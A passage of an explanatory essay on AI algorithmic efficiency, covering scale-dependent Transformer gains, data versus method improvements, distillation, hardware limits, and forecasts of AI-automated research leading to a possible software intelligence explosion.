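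Another small-scale test gave a similar result. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes experiments by his team at the University of Chicago on a model with 165 million parameters, where three improvements gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. One, FlashAttention, reorders the arithmetic so that the chip moves less data, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The gain in compute alone was therefore probably smaller.

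### Why the gain grows with compute

The missing factor could come from the size of the models. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with increasing amounts of compute, and fitted a scaling law to each type:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the training compute and *E* is the error floor. The exponent *α* determines how fast the error above the floor falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer with the four old parts had a value of 0.089, so those parts hardly change the exponent.

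The efficiency gain is the ratio of the compute the two methods need to reach the same error. Write 1 for the LSTM and 2 for the Transformer. The floor is a property of the text, so it is the same for both and cancels out:

*A*₁ · *C*₁^(−*α*₁) = *A*₂ · *C*₂^(−*α*₂)

Solving for *C*₁ and dividing by *C*₂ gives the gain:

*C*₁/*C*₂ = (*A*₁/*A*₂)^(1/*α*₁) · *C*₂^(*α*₂/*α*₁ − 1)

The first factor is constant. If the exponents are equal, the power of *C*₂ is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. With exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, the power is 0.39, so ten times the compute makes the gain about 2.4 times as large.

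Two measured points give nearly the same power. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites gains of 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, from an earlier version of the study. Compute grew 30-fold between these points and the gain grew 4.1-fold, so the gain grew as compute to the power of about 0.42. The table starts from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and applies each power.

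| Compute used to train the Transformer (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM, power 0.42 | Gain over the LSTM, power 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3x | 6.3x |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26x | 24x |
| 10¹⁸ | about 110x | about 90x |
| 10²⁰ | about 760x | about 550x |
| 10²³ | about 13,600x | about 8,000x |

Ho gives a total efficiency gain of over 20,000x at 10²³ FLOP. This total includes changes besides the Transformer, so it is roughly consistent with the first column.

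The latest version of the study estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360x for 2023. This figure assumes a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which follows the trend for notable models in general but is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 1.9 |
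| All other changes | 2.6x | 1.4 |

The Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, counted in doublings. All the improvements together may give only about a 20x gain at the small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and his co-authors note that this is less than the 32x improvement in hardware that would have occurred in ten years under Moore's law.

So at least one improvement in AI resembles the best cases in other fields, since a single change of method accounts for most of the gain, and the gain grows with the size of the problem. But for the fast Fourier transform, anyone can count the steps and prove how large the gain is, even for a trillion measurements. Nobody has derived the slopes 0.067 and 0.093 from how the networks work. They were fitted to a limited range of experiments and could change outside that range.

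### How far the curves can be trusted

The LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 10²² and 10²³ FLOP rely on extending the curve by five or six orders of magnitude. The team tested how the total gain for 2023 changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured. With the error at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value, the gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. That range includes both 22,000x and an estimate a tenth as large.

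Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave a total of 6,930x, twice the figure in the latest version. Better-tuned LSTMs could change the total again. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, but very few people have tried to scale up LSTMs. Plain gradient descent also looked hopeless for Transformers until someone found settings that closed most of the gap.

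The fitted curve implies a gain of about 91x at the scale of the first Transformer, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The Transformer's gains in translation offer a rough check on that estimate, because they are measured against systems that developers had built to perform well. The gain was 61x over an older LSTM system and 9x over a stronger one from 2016. The 2016 system already used a form of attention, which narrows the difference. These results support a large gain but suggest that the curve may overestimate it.

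A gain that depends on scale also makes it unclear what "progress per year" means. Byrnes imagines a world in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only build larger models. Efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise every year, even though nobody had improved the algorithm since 2018. Gundlach and his co-authors show this effect in a series of increasingly large modern models, whose efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

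Byrnes concludes that the rate of 3x a year estimated from word-prediction tests is mostly an artefact of this kind. A reader objected that the study behind that rate included many models from after 2018, trained at different times with different amounts of compute. The reader argued that if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the statistics should in principle have shown it, but admitted that compute and date rise together so closely in the data that their effects are hard to separate.

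Forethought, a research organisation, calculated how much of the gain depends on larger training runs. Using the earlier version of the study, it estimates a total gain of 21,400x by 2025, given the actual growth in compute. If every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same improvements would have produced a gain of 155x, almost all of it from the Transformer. Much of the measured gain therefore exists only because developers chose to train larger models. The gains from faster sorting and Fourier transform algorithms also grew with the size of the problem, but the data determined that size.

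### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers added huge amounts of artificial text, including maths, code and multiple-choice questions, to cover the skills models are tested on.

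Millidge compares this to giving an exam to two equally gifted children, one who grew up in the jungle and one whose parents spent years preparing them for that exam. The second child does much better, but the first knows more about the jungle. Similarly, he expects that Llama 2 contains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. This kind of gain reduces the compute needed to reach a given score, but the two models that reach it don't have the same abilities.

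Companies' spending on data supports his view. He notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he can tell. Experts such as doctors and PhDs write questions and worked answers for these two companies. He sees this as a return to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write down what specialists knew. It also fits badly with Sutton's lesson, since people are again supplying the knowledge, though this time as examples.

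Byrnes offers no measurements, and comparing published models can't settle the question because they differ in both data and methods. One of his readers cited Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, as an example of better methods because it matched two public model families from 2023 on a reasoning test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the result equally well.

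Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using publicly known training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Over the six years, better data improved efficiency 12x and better methods improved it 3.7x.

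Together, the new method and the new data improved on the old pair by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44x, so they seem to overlap, as with the Model T engine. Data still clearly accounts for the larger share, at this scale and on these tests.

This finding is less certain for large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text. A large model can learn from a mixed collection and would run out of text sooner if its developers threw much away. Forethought cites research which found that, with enough compute, unfiltered data worked best. Most of the collections in the experiment are also selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting within a fixed archive are limited.

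Better data and the Transformer partly explain different measurements. The 22,000x estimate is based on the error in predicting two fixed collections of text. Training on better textbooks and exam questions does little to reduce that error, so better data probably explains only a small part of the estimate. Changes in data have more effect on the estimates from tests of knowledge, maths and programming, which include the highest rates of 16x to 60x a year. Ho adds that models have improved over the past year although training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on larger training runs.

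### Learning from a larger model

A large model can produce better training data for a small model, as in distillation. At each position in a text, the large model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which gives the small model much more information than the single token that actually came next.

DistilBERT, an early case, is a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. Ho reports that it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of BERT's compute to train. That is a 33x gain if we count only DistilBERT's own training and ignore the lost 3% of performance. But someone had to train BERT first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. As with the weather models, the saving comes from doing a large computation once. Epoch AI's newsletter also points out that distillation doesn't give developers access to abilities beyond those of the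 large model.

A reader questioned Byrnes's view that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs, arguing that it should have helped only once, because after its invention small models improve just as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes answered with an example in which one developer distils an older large model into one with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer, better model into one with 40 billion. The two small models could be equally good, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller size. If so, the cost of running a model falls each time someone pays to improve the largest models.

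### Faster code and its ceiling

Some of the efficiency gains come from fitting the program to the chip. Engineers reorder calculations to reduce waiting, divide the work among thousands of chips, and use less precise numbers. Byrnes thinks such work could make a first, careless version of a program 20 times more efficient, and that engineers might still find another threefold improvement many months later.

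These gains have a ceiling because a chip can't exceed its top speed. Another of Byrnes's readers listed published figures for how much of that speed large training runs reached: 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and about 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. A run at 40% can speed up by at most 2.5x. Lower precision has a limit too, since a number needs at least one bit. Going from 16 bits to 1 would bring a 16x speedup if speed rose in proportion, but models would probably become useless long before precision fell to 1 bit.

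Engineers also have to keep improving the code just to hold these percentages steady as groups of chips grow. A programmer in another field who made a slow routine 20 times faster could keep the gain for decades, but AI developers have to redo part of the work each time they buy new chips.

### Where nanochat's 600x came from

Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, the small model that matches GPT-2's test results for $73 instead of about $43,000. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, while the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained nanochat on eight Nvidia chips in three hours. Byrnes divides the difference of about 600x into four factors:

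| Cause | Factor | Reduces the number of operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | no |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5x | no |
| Better learning methods | 5x | yes |
| Better data | 8x | yes |

The factor of 6 is seven years of hardware progress at Epoch AI's rate of 30% a year. Byrnes guessed the other three factors so that the product would be 600, and he says he didn't check them in detail. He gives data the largest share because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages. The tests cover knowledge and reasoning, so the educational pages are much better preparation.

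Patel and Han's experiment gives these guesses some support, because it started from GPT-2's design and an open copy of its Reddit pages. They measured gains of 3.7x from methods and 12x from data, where Byrnes has 5x and 8x. However, the two together gave only about 15x, compared with his 40x. The two comparisons end with different models and use different tests, so the gap doesn't prove him wrong, but the split between methods and data is less certain than it looks in the table.

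Nothing in this breakdown resembles the replacement of exhaustive search with an efficient algorithm. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the biggest known change of method predates this period. The 600-fold fall in cost came from four moderate factors, the largest of which involves the training data.

### Newer designs and optimisers

Byrnes estimates that learning methods have contributed an efficiency gain of less than 10x since 2018, not counting the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He multiplies up to 3x for sparse models, 1.5x for the small improvements that Gundlach and his co-authors examined in their study, and 2x for everything they left out, to get up to 9x. A reader replied that Gundlach and his co-authors had tested about six of more than forty improvements, and listed many that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers use. One of the study's authors answered that it covers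 only the period up to the first half of 2023, and that the newer methods are important.

Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, are the strongest candidate for another scale-dependent gain. Such a model contains many small networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 sends a token through eight of 256 experts, plus one that handles every token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without using all its parameters on every token.

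Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that sparse models give a 2x gain at any scale. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's post about the study, thinks this is too low. Sparse and ordinary models need different amounts of text per active parameter, so a comparison that gives both the same amount puts one at a disadvantage. Forethought cites two later papers which suggest that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20x with a hundredth of that compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the study's total for 2023 from 3,360x to about 11,800x.

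New optimisers, the rules that turn a gradient into changes to the parameters, look more like constant-factor improvements. The best-known recent one is Muon, which some developers now use instead of AdamW. The reader who listed the missing improvements estimates its gain at about 2x. Gundlach and his co-authors cite scaling studies in which Muon hardly changed the exponent, so its advantage should stay about the same in larger runs.

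Most new forms of attention save memory. As a Transformer generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and in long texts these fill the chip's memory. The original design has many attention units running in parallel, each with its own stored results. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, lets them share one set. According to Josephson, it saves no training compute. It also made the models slightly worse, but later versions, including the one DeepSeek uses, recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. Byrnes considers these methods very important because they make long texts practical, but he found no way to express their value as an efficiency gain.

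DeepSeek-V3 combined a sparse design, memory-saving attention and low-precision arithmetic. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, about one-eleventh of the 30.8 million used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was trained on more powerful chips. Josephson counts DeepSeek-V3 among the best models of its day. It used fewer operations per token, lower-precision arithmetic and different data from the Llama model, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one method contributed.

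Millidge thinks the main new algorithm of recent years is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is used to train reasoning models. The model tries a problem many times, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If a weak model never finds a correct answer, there is nothing to strengthen. He thinks the method began to work largely because ordinary training had made models good enough to succeed sometimes. Forethought therefore expects the gain from this method to grow with scale too, but nobody has published a curve relating that gain to compute, like the one Gundlach and his co-authors published for the Transformer.

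## Whether further gains would arrive as large jumps

The fourth premise is that researchers can soon find methods that need far less compute, and that some of these gains will arrive as large jumps, meaning at least a tenfold reduction within about a year. Even the Transformer is a borderline case, since in translation it needed only 9 times less compute than a strong system from the year before. Most of its advantage over LSTMs appeared later, as developers trained larger models.

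### How much room a method leaves

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes an older debate about how quickly people approach the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow once they work seriously on a machine-learning problem. Some think this happens soon, a view Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly get close to the state of the art in three years, which would mean catching up with 27 years of research in 60 person-years of work.

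Others think every method can be improved in very many ways, which take thousands of person-years to find and together cut the compute it needs by orders of magnitude.

If researchers soon reach the ceiling on a method's efficiency, there is little left to gain from improving Transformers. Byrnes leans towards this view and concludes that a change of method would bring sudden gains. For example, a new method might eventually need 1,000 times less compute than present ones, although its first working version needs only 3 times less. If getting near the ceiling takes 60 person-years of work, a laboratory with 60 researchers could make the remaining 300-fold gain in a year. If it takes 6,000 person-years, 600 researchers would need ten years, and the compute required would fall by a factor of only about 1.8 a year.

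Byrnes thinks better learning methods have brought language models less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He takes this as evidence, though not strong evidence, for a ceiling that people reach quickly. He also expects progress on the next method to be more sudden than it was for language models, because the method wouldn't depend on collecting training data and would need so little compute that researchers could test new ideas much faster.

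A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough idea of how much work such improvements take. Since 2024, participants have competed to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed error in the shortest time. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole gain would take about 350 successive 1% speedups and 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

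METR considers its estimate very uncertain, and the contestants could use ideas from the whole field without doing the research behind them. Some of the speedup comes from faster code rather than fewer operations. Even so, three person-years is much closer to Christiano's 60 than to several thousand. The contest supports the idea that people can make most of the available improvements quickly, but the contestants made them in many small steps. One of Byrnes's readers found that the early records brought larger improvements than the later ones.

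### New methods start out behind

Christiano expects gradual progress even when the method changes. In a 2018 essay on how fast AI might take off, he argued that a slightly worse version usually comes before a powerful system. If many groups are looking for improvements and can earn a lot of money from them, someone will use the worse version as soon as it is good enough. A new method also has to compete with an old one that engineers have tuned for years, so at first it may offer little or no advantage. The mostly smooth records that Grace found in other fields fit this account.

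According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, and fix it.

The argument from competition is weaker for methods that few people are working on. Most laboratories are trying to improve Transformers, so they could overlook an alternative for a long time. A method that starts out behind can also cause a sudden change when it overtakes the established one. For example, suppose the established method improves 1.5x a year, while a new one starts 100 times less efficient but improves 10x a year. The new method overtakes the old one after about two and a half years. Anyone who follows only the best results would then see progress speed up from 1.5x to 10x a year, although researchers working on the new method would have expected it.

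Smooth averages don't rule out large jumps, because they can hide jumps on single tasks, as they did for SAT solvers. Language models do thousands of different tasks, so their average progress should also look steady if each improvement helps with only a few of them. A better learning algorithm could improve all the tasks at once, much as the 1998 version of CPLEX made the average whole-number planning problem almost ten times faster to solve.

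### Ideas that need a large run to show their value

Researchers usually test ideas on small models because large training runs are expensive, so they can overlook a method whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose a new design is exactly as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its relative efficiency grows as compute to the power of 0.2. In a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would need 2.5 times as much compute as the old design, so a researcher would probably abandon it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need 6.3 times less compute than the old design. A run of that size cost about $10 million in 2019, so nobody could afford to test hundreds of ideas at that scale.

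Small tests can also make an idea look too good. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. Companies therefore use a lot of compute for testing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

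This compute bottleneck slows the search for new methods, but it can also make the gain from a late discovery larger. In its analysis of scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought points out that an idea that gives a 3x efficiency gain today might give 100x if researchers found it later and used it in much larger training runs. If the gain grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's did in small experiments, going from 3x to 100x would take about 8,000 times as much compute, or roughly six years of growth at the recent rate of 4x to 5x a year.

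However, larger runs also make such an idea easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and researchers would notice it at once, with less skill than they needed in 2017. As long as compute keeps growing, researchers will therefore probably find many scale-dependent methods before the gains become enormous, which makes very large jumps less likely.

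Forethought thinks the same evidence could support either faster or slower software progress if compute stopped growing. Progress might be slower because much of the past gain came from larger training runs. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and further progress would have depended on finding another improvement as large as the Transformer.

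Progress could be faster if each scale has its own supply of improvements, because what researchers found with small training runs would then be a poor guide to what they could find with larger ones. Researchers using 10³² FLOP per training run might find many useful algorithms that they could not find at 10²⁷. Nobody has measured how the supply changes with scale, whereas the case for slower progress has some experimental support.

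### When AI systems do the research

Efficiency could also improve very fast without any large jump, if AI systems took over the research and produced small improvements quickly enough. More efficient software would let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these would improve the software further. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this feedback would run out or lead to a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware.

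Whether further gains would arrive as large jumps depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. The "returns to software research", *r*, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful research, either because each AI system needs half the compute or because it is more capable.

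With *r* = 1, each doubling needs twice as much new work as the previous one. The previous doubling also provided twice as many AI researchers, so the time per doubling stays the same. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the one before. The top of this fraction is how much the required work grows, and the bottom is how much the number of researchers grows. Above *r* = 1 the doublings get faster, and below it they get slower. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take:

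| Returns (*r*) | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.4 | 25 days | 20 days | 17 days | 14 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

With *r* = 3, software would double infinitely many times in less than three months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall as the software approached the limits of the hardware. Eth and Davidson see no reason why those limits should be just above human ability. With *r* = 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 32-fold in ten months. A forecaster who looked only at the total might mistake that gain for a large jump, although it could consist of hundreds of small improvements.

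### How large the returns have been

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth in software efficiency by the growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, including some of those where programmers have moved away from brute force:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
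| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Textbook algorithms | about 4 |

The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant to modern AI, the range is 0.8 to 2.4. This estimate measures effort by the number of people publishing in the field, which ignores changes in the average researcher's ability. It also concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute needed to use one.

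The figure for textbook algorithms is the least reliable. Eth and Davidson calculate it by dividing a 28% yearly improvement by 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. The 28% is Sherry and Thompson's rate for the median algorithm family at a problem size of one billion. But few programmers work on new algorithms, and the yearly rate averages over long periods without improvement. Eth and Davidson advise treating the result with particular caution.

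They raise their estimate for AI to between 1 and 4, because most of the figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers could no longer pick the easiest improvements at each new scale of compute. This range includes both accelerating and slowing progress, so it doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen.

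There may be ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop failing ones sooner. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can be informative. But the most useful experiments might need larger models as the best systems improve, which would offset some of the compute saved.

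Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30x gain, for example, could make a run a third as long and still leave a 10x gain for training a larger model. If the first run took two months and each later run took two-thirds as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into six months. This assumes that efficiency keeps improving fast enough to allow both shorter runs and better models.

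Ho suggests two corrections to estimates of *r* for language models, one that would raise it and one that would lower it. Many estimates assume that efficiency improves 3x a year, but he thinks 10x is closer. Since *r* counts doublings, that change alone would roughly double it. The models behind these estimates also attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort, and correcting this would lower *r*. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho leans against an explosion because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but he still gives a probability of about 15% to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

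### What AI systems have made more efficient

AI systems have already found some improvements themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that do best on an automatic test. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Applied recursively to 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the new method would use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

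Anthropic reports much larger gains from a test it gives to each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

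These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they show Claude rapidly getting better at rewriting code. They don't show that Claude found a learning method 52 times as efficient as the one it started with. Anthropic sets the goal and the checks in advance, and a program can become much faster without doing less arithmetic, as NumPy's matrix multiplication shows. Large training runs already use carefully tuned code, so they have far less room for this kind of speedup.

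The speedrun is a harder test because its code is already highly optimised. METR gave six AI models the version from March 2026, after 78 records, and allowed them to spend up to $10,000 on compute. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. On this comparison, the gain depends partly on how many easy improvements people have left, so equally capable systems can produce a 52x speedup of untuned code and a small improvement to tuned code.

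Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a more open-ended research problem: how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. But the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products. An AI system that generates hundreds of ideas for more efficient training would face the same difficulty, because someone would still have to find out which ones work at full scale.

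### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI systems would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 raises a model's index by 6.5 points, and they assume that an efficiency gain of the same size has the same effect. They set the returns to research at 1, so research effort has to grow at least as fast as efficiency to keep up the pace. A 6.5-point gain must therefore make research at least 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

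They put the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would require a gain of almost 12x over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even 4x is probably too high, and Anthropic also expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

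They conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, but this depends heavily on the assumed returns. If *r* were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and the estimated 9% would be enough. If *r* were 0.5, it would rise to about 31%. Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware includes both values of *r*. The recent rate can also be higher than the average over 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the rate for those points would be about 17%, which is above the threshold for *r* = 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising, and cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

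The acceleration could also be temporary, because AI systems may improve only some parts of the work. If two necessary steps each take half the compute, cutting one step's compute by a factor of 52 reduces the total by slightly less than half, and further improvements to that step save little more. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". It would end unless AI systems also learned to improve the other step. Steps close to a natural limit, such as a chip's top speed, would cause the same problem.

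Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call these estimates very loose and a first draft. They list several possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and compute, but don't find the evidence for any overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI agents to help most with improvements that take little computing to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Checking a new network design takes more, because someone may have to train a large model to see whether it works. If so, AI research by AI systems would at first bring many small gains rather than a large one like the Transformer. But Cunningham and colleagues also think that an agent trying only to raise a test score could happen upon a way for models to learn from far less data, which could quickly improve their performance on much more than that test.
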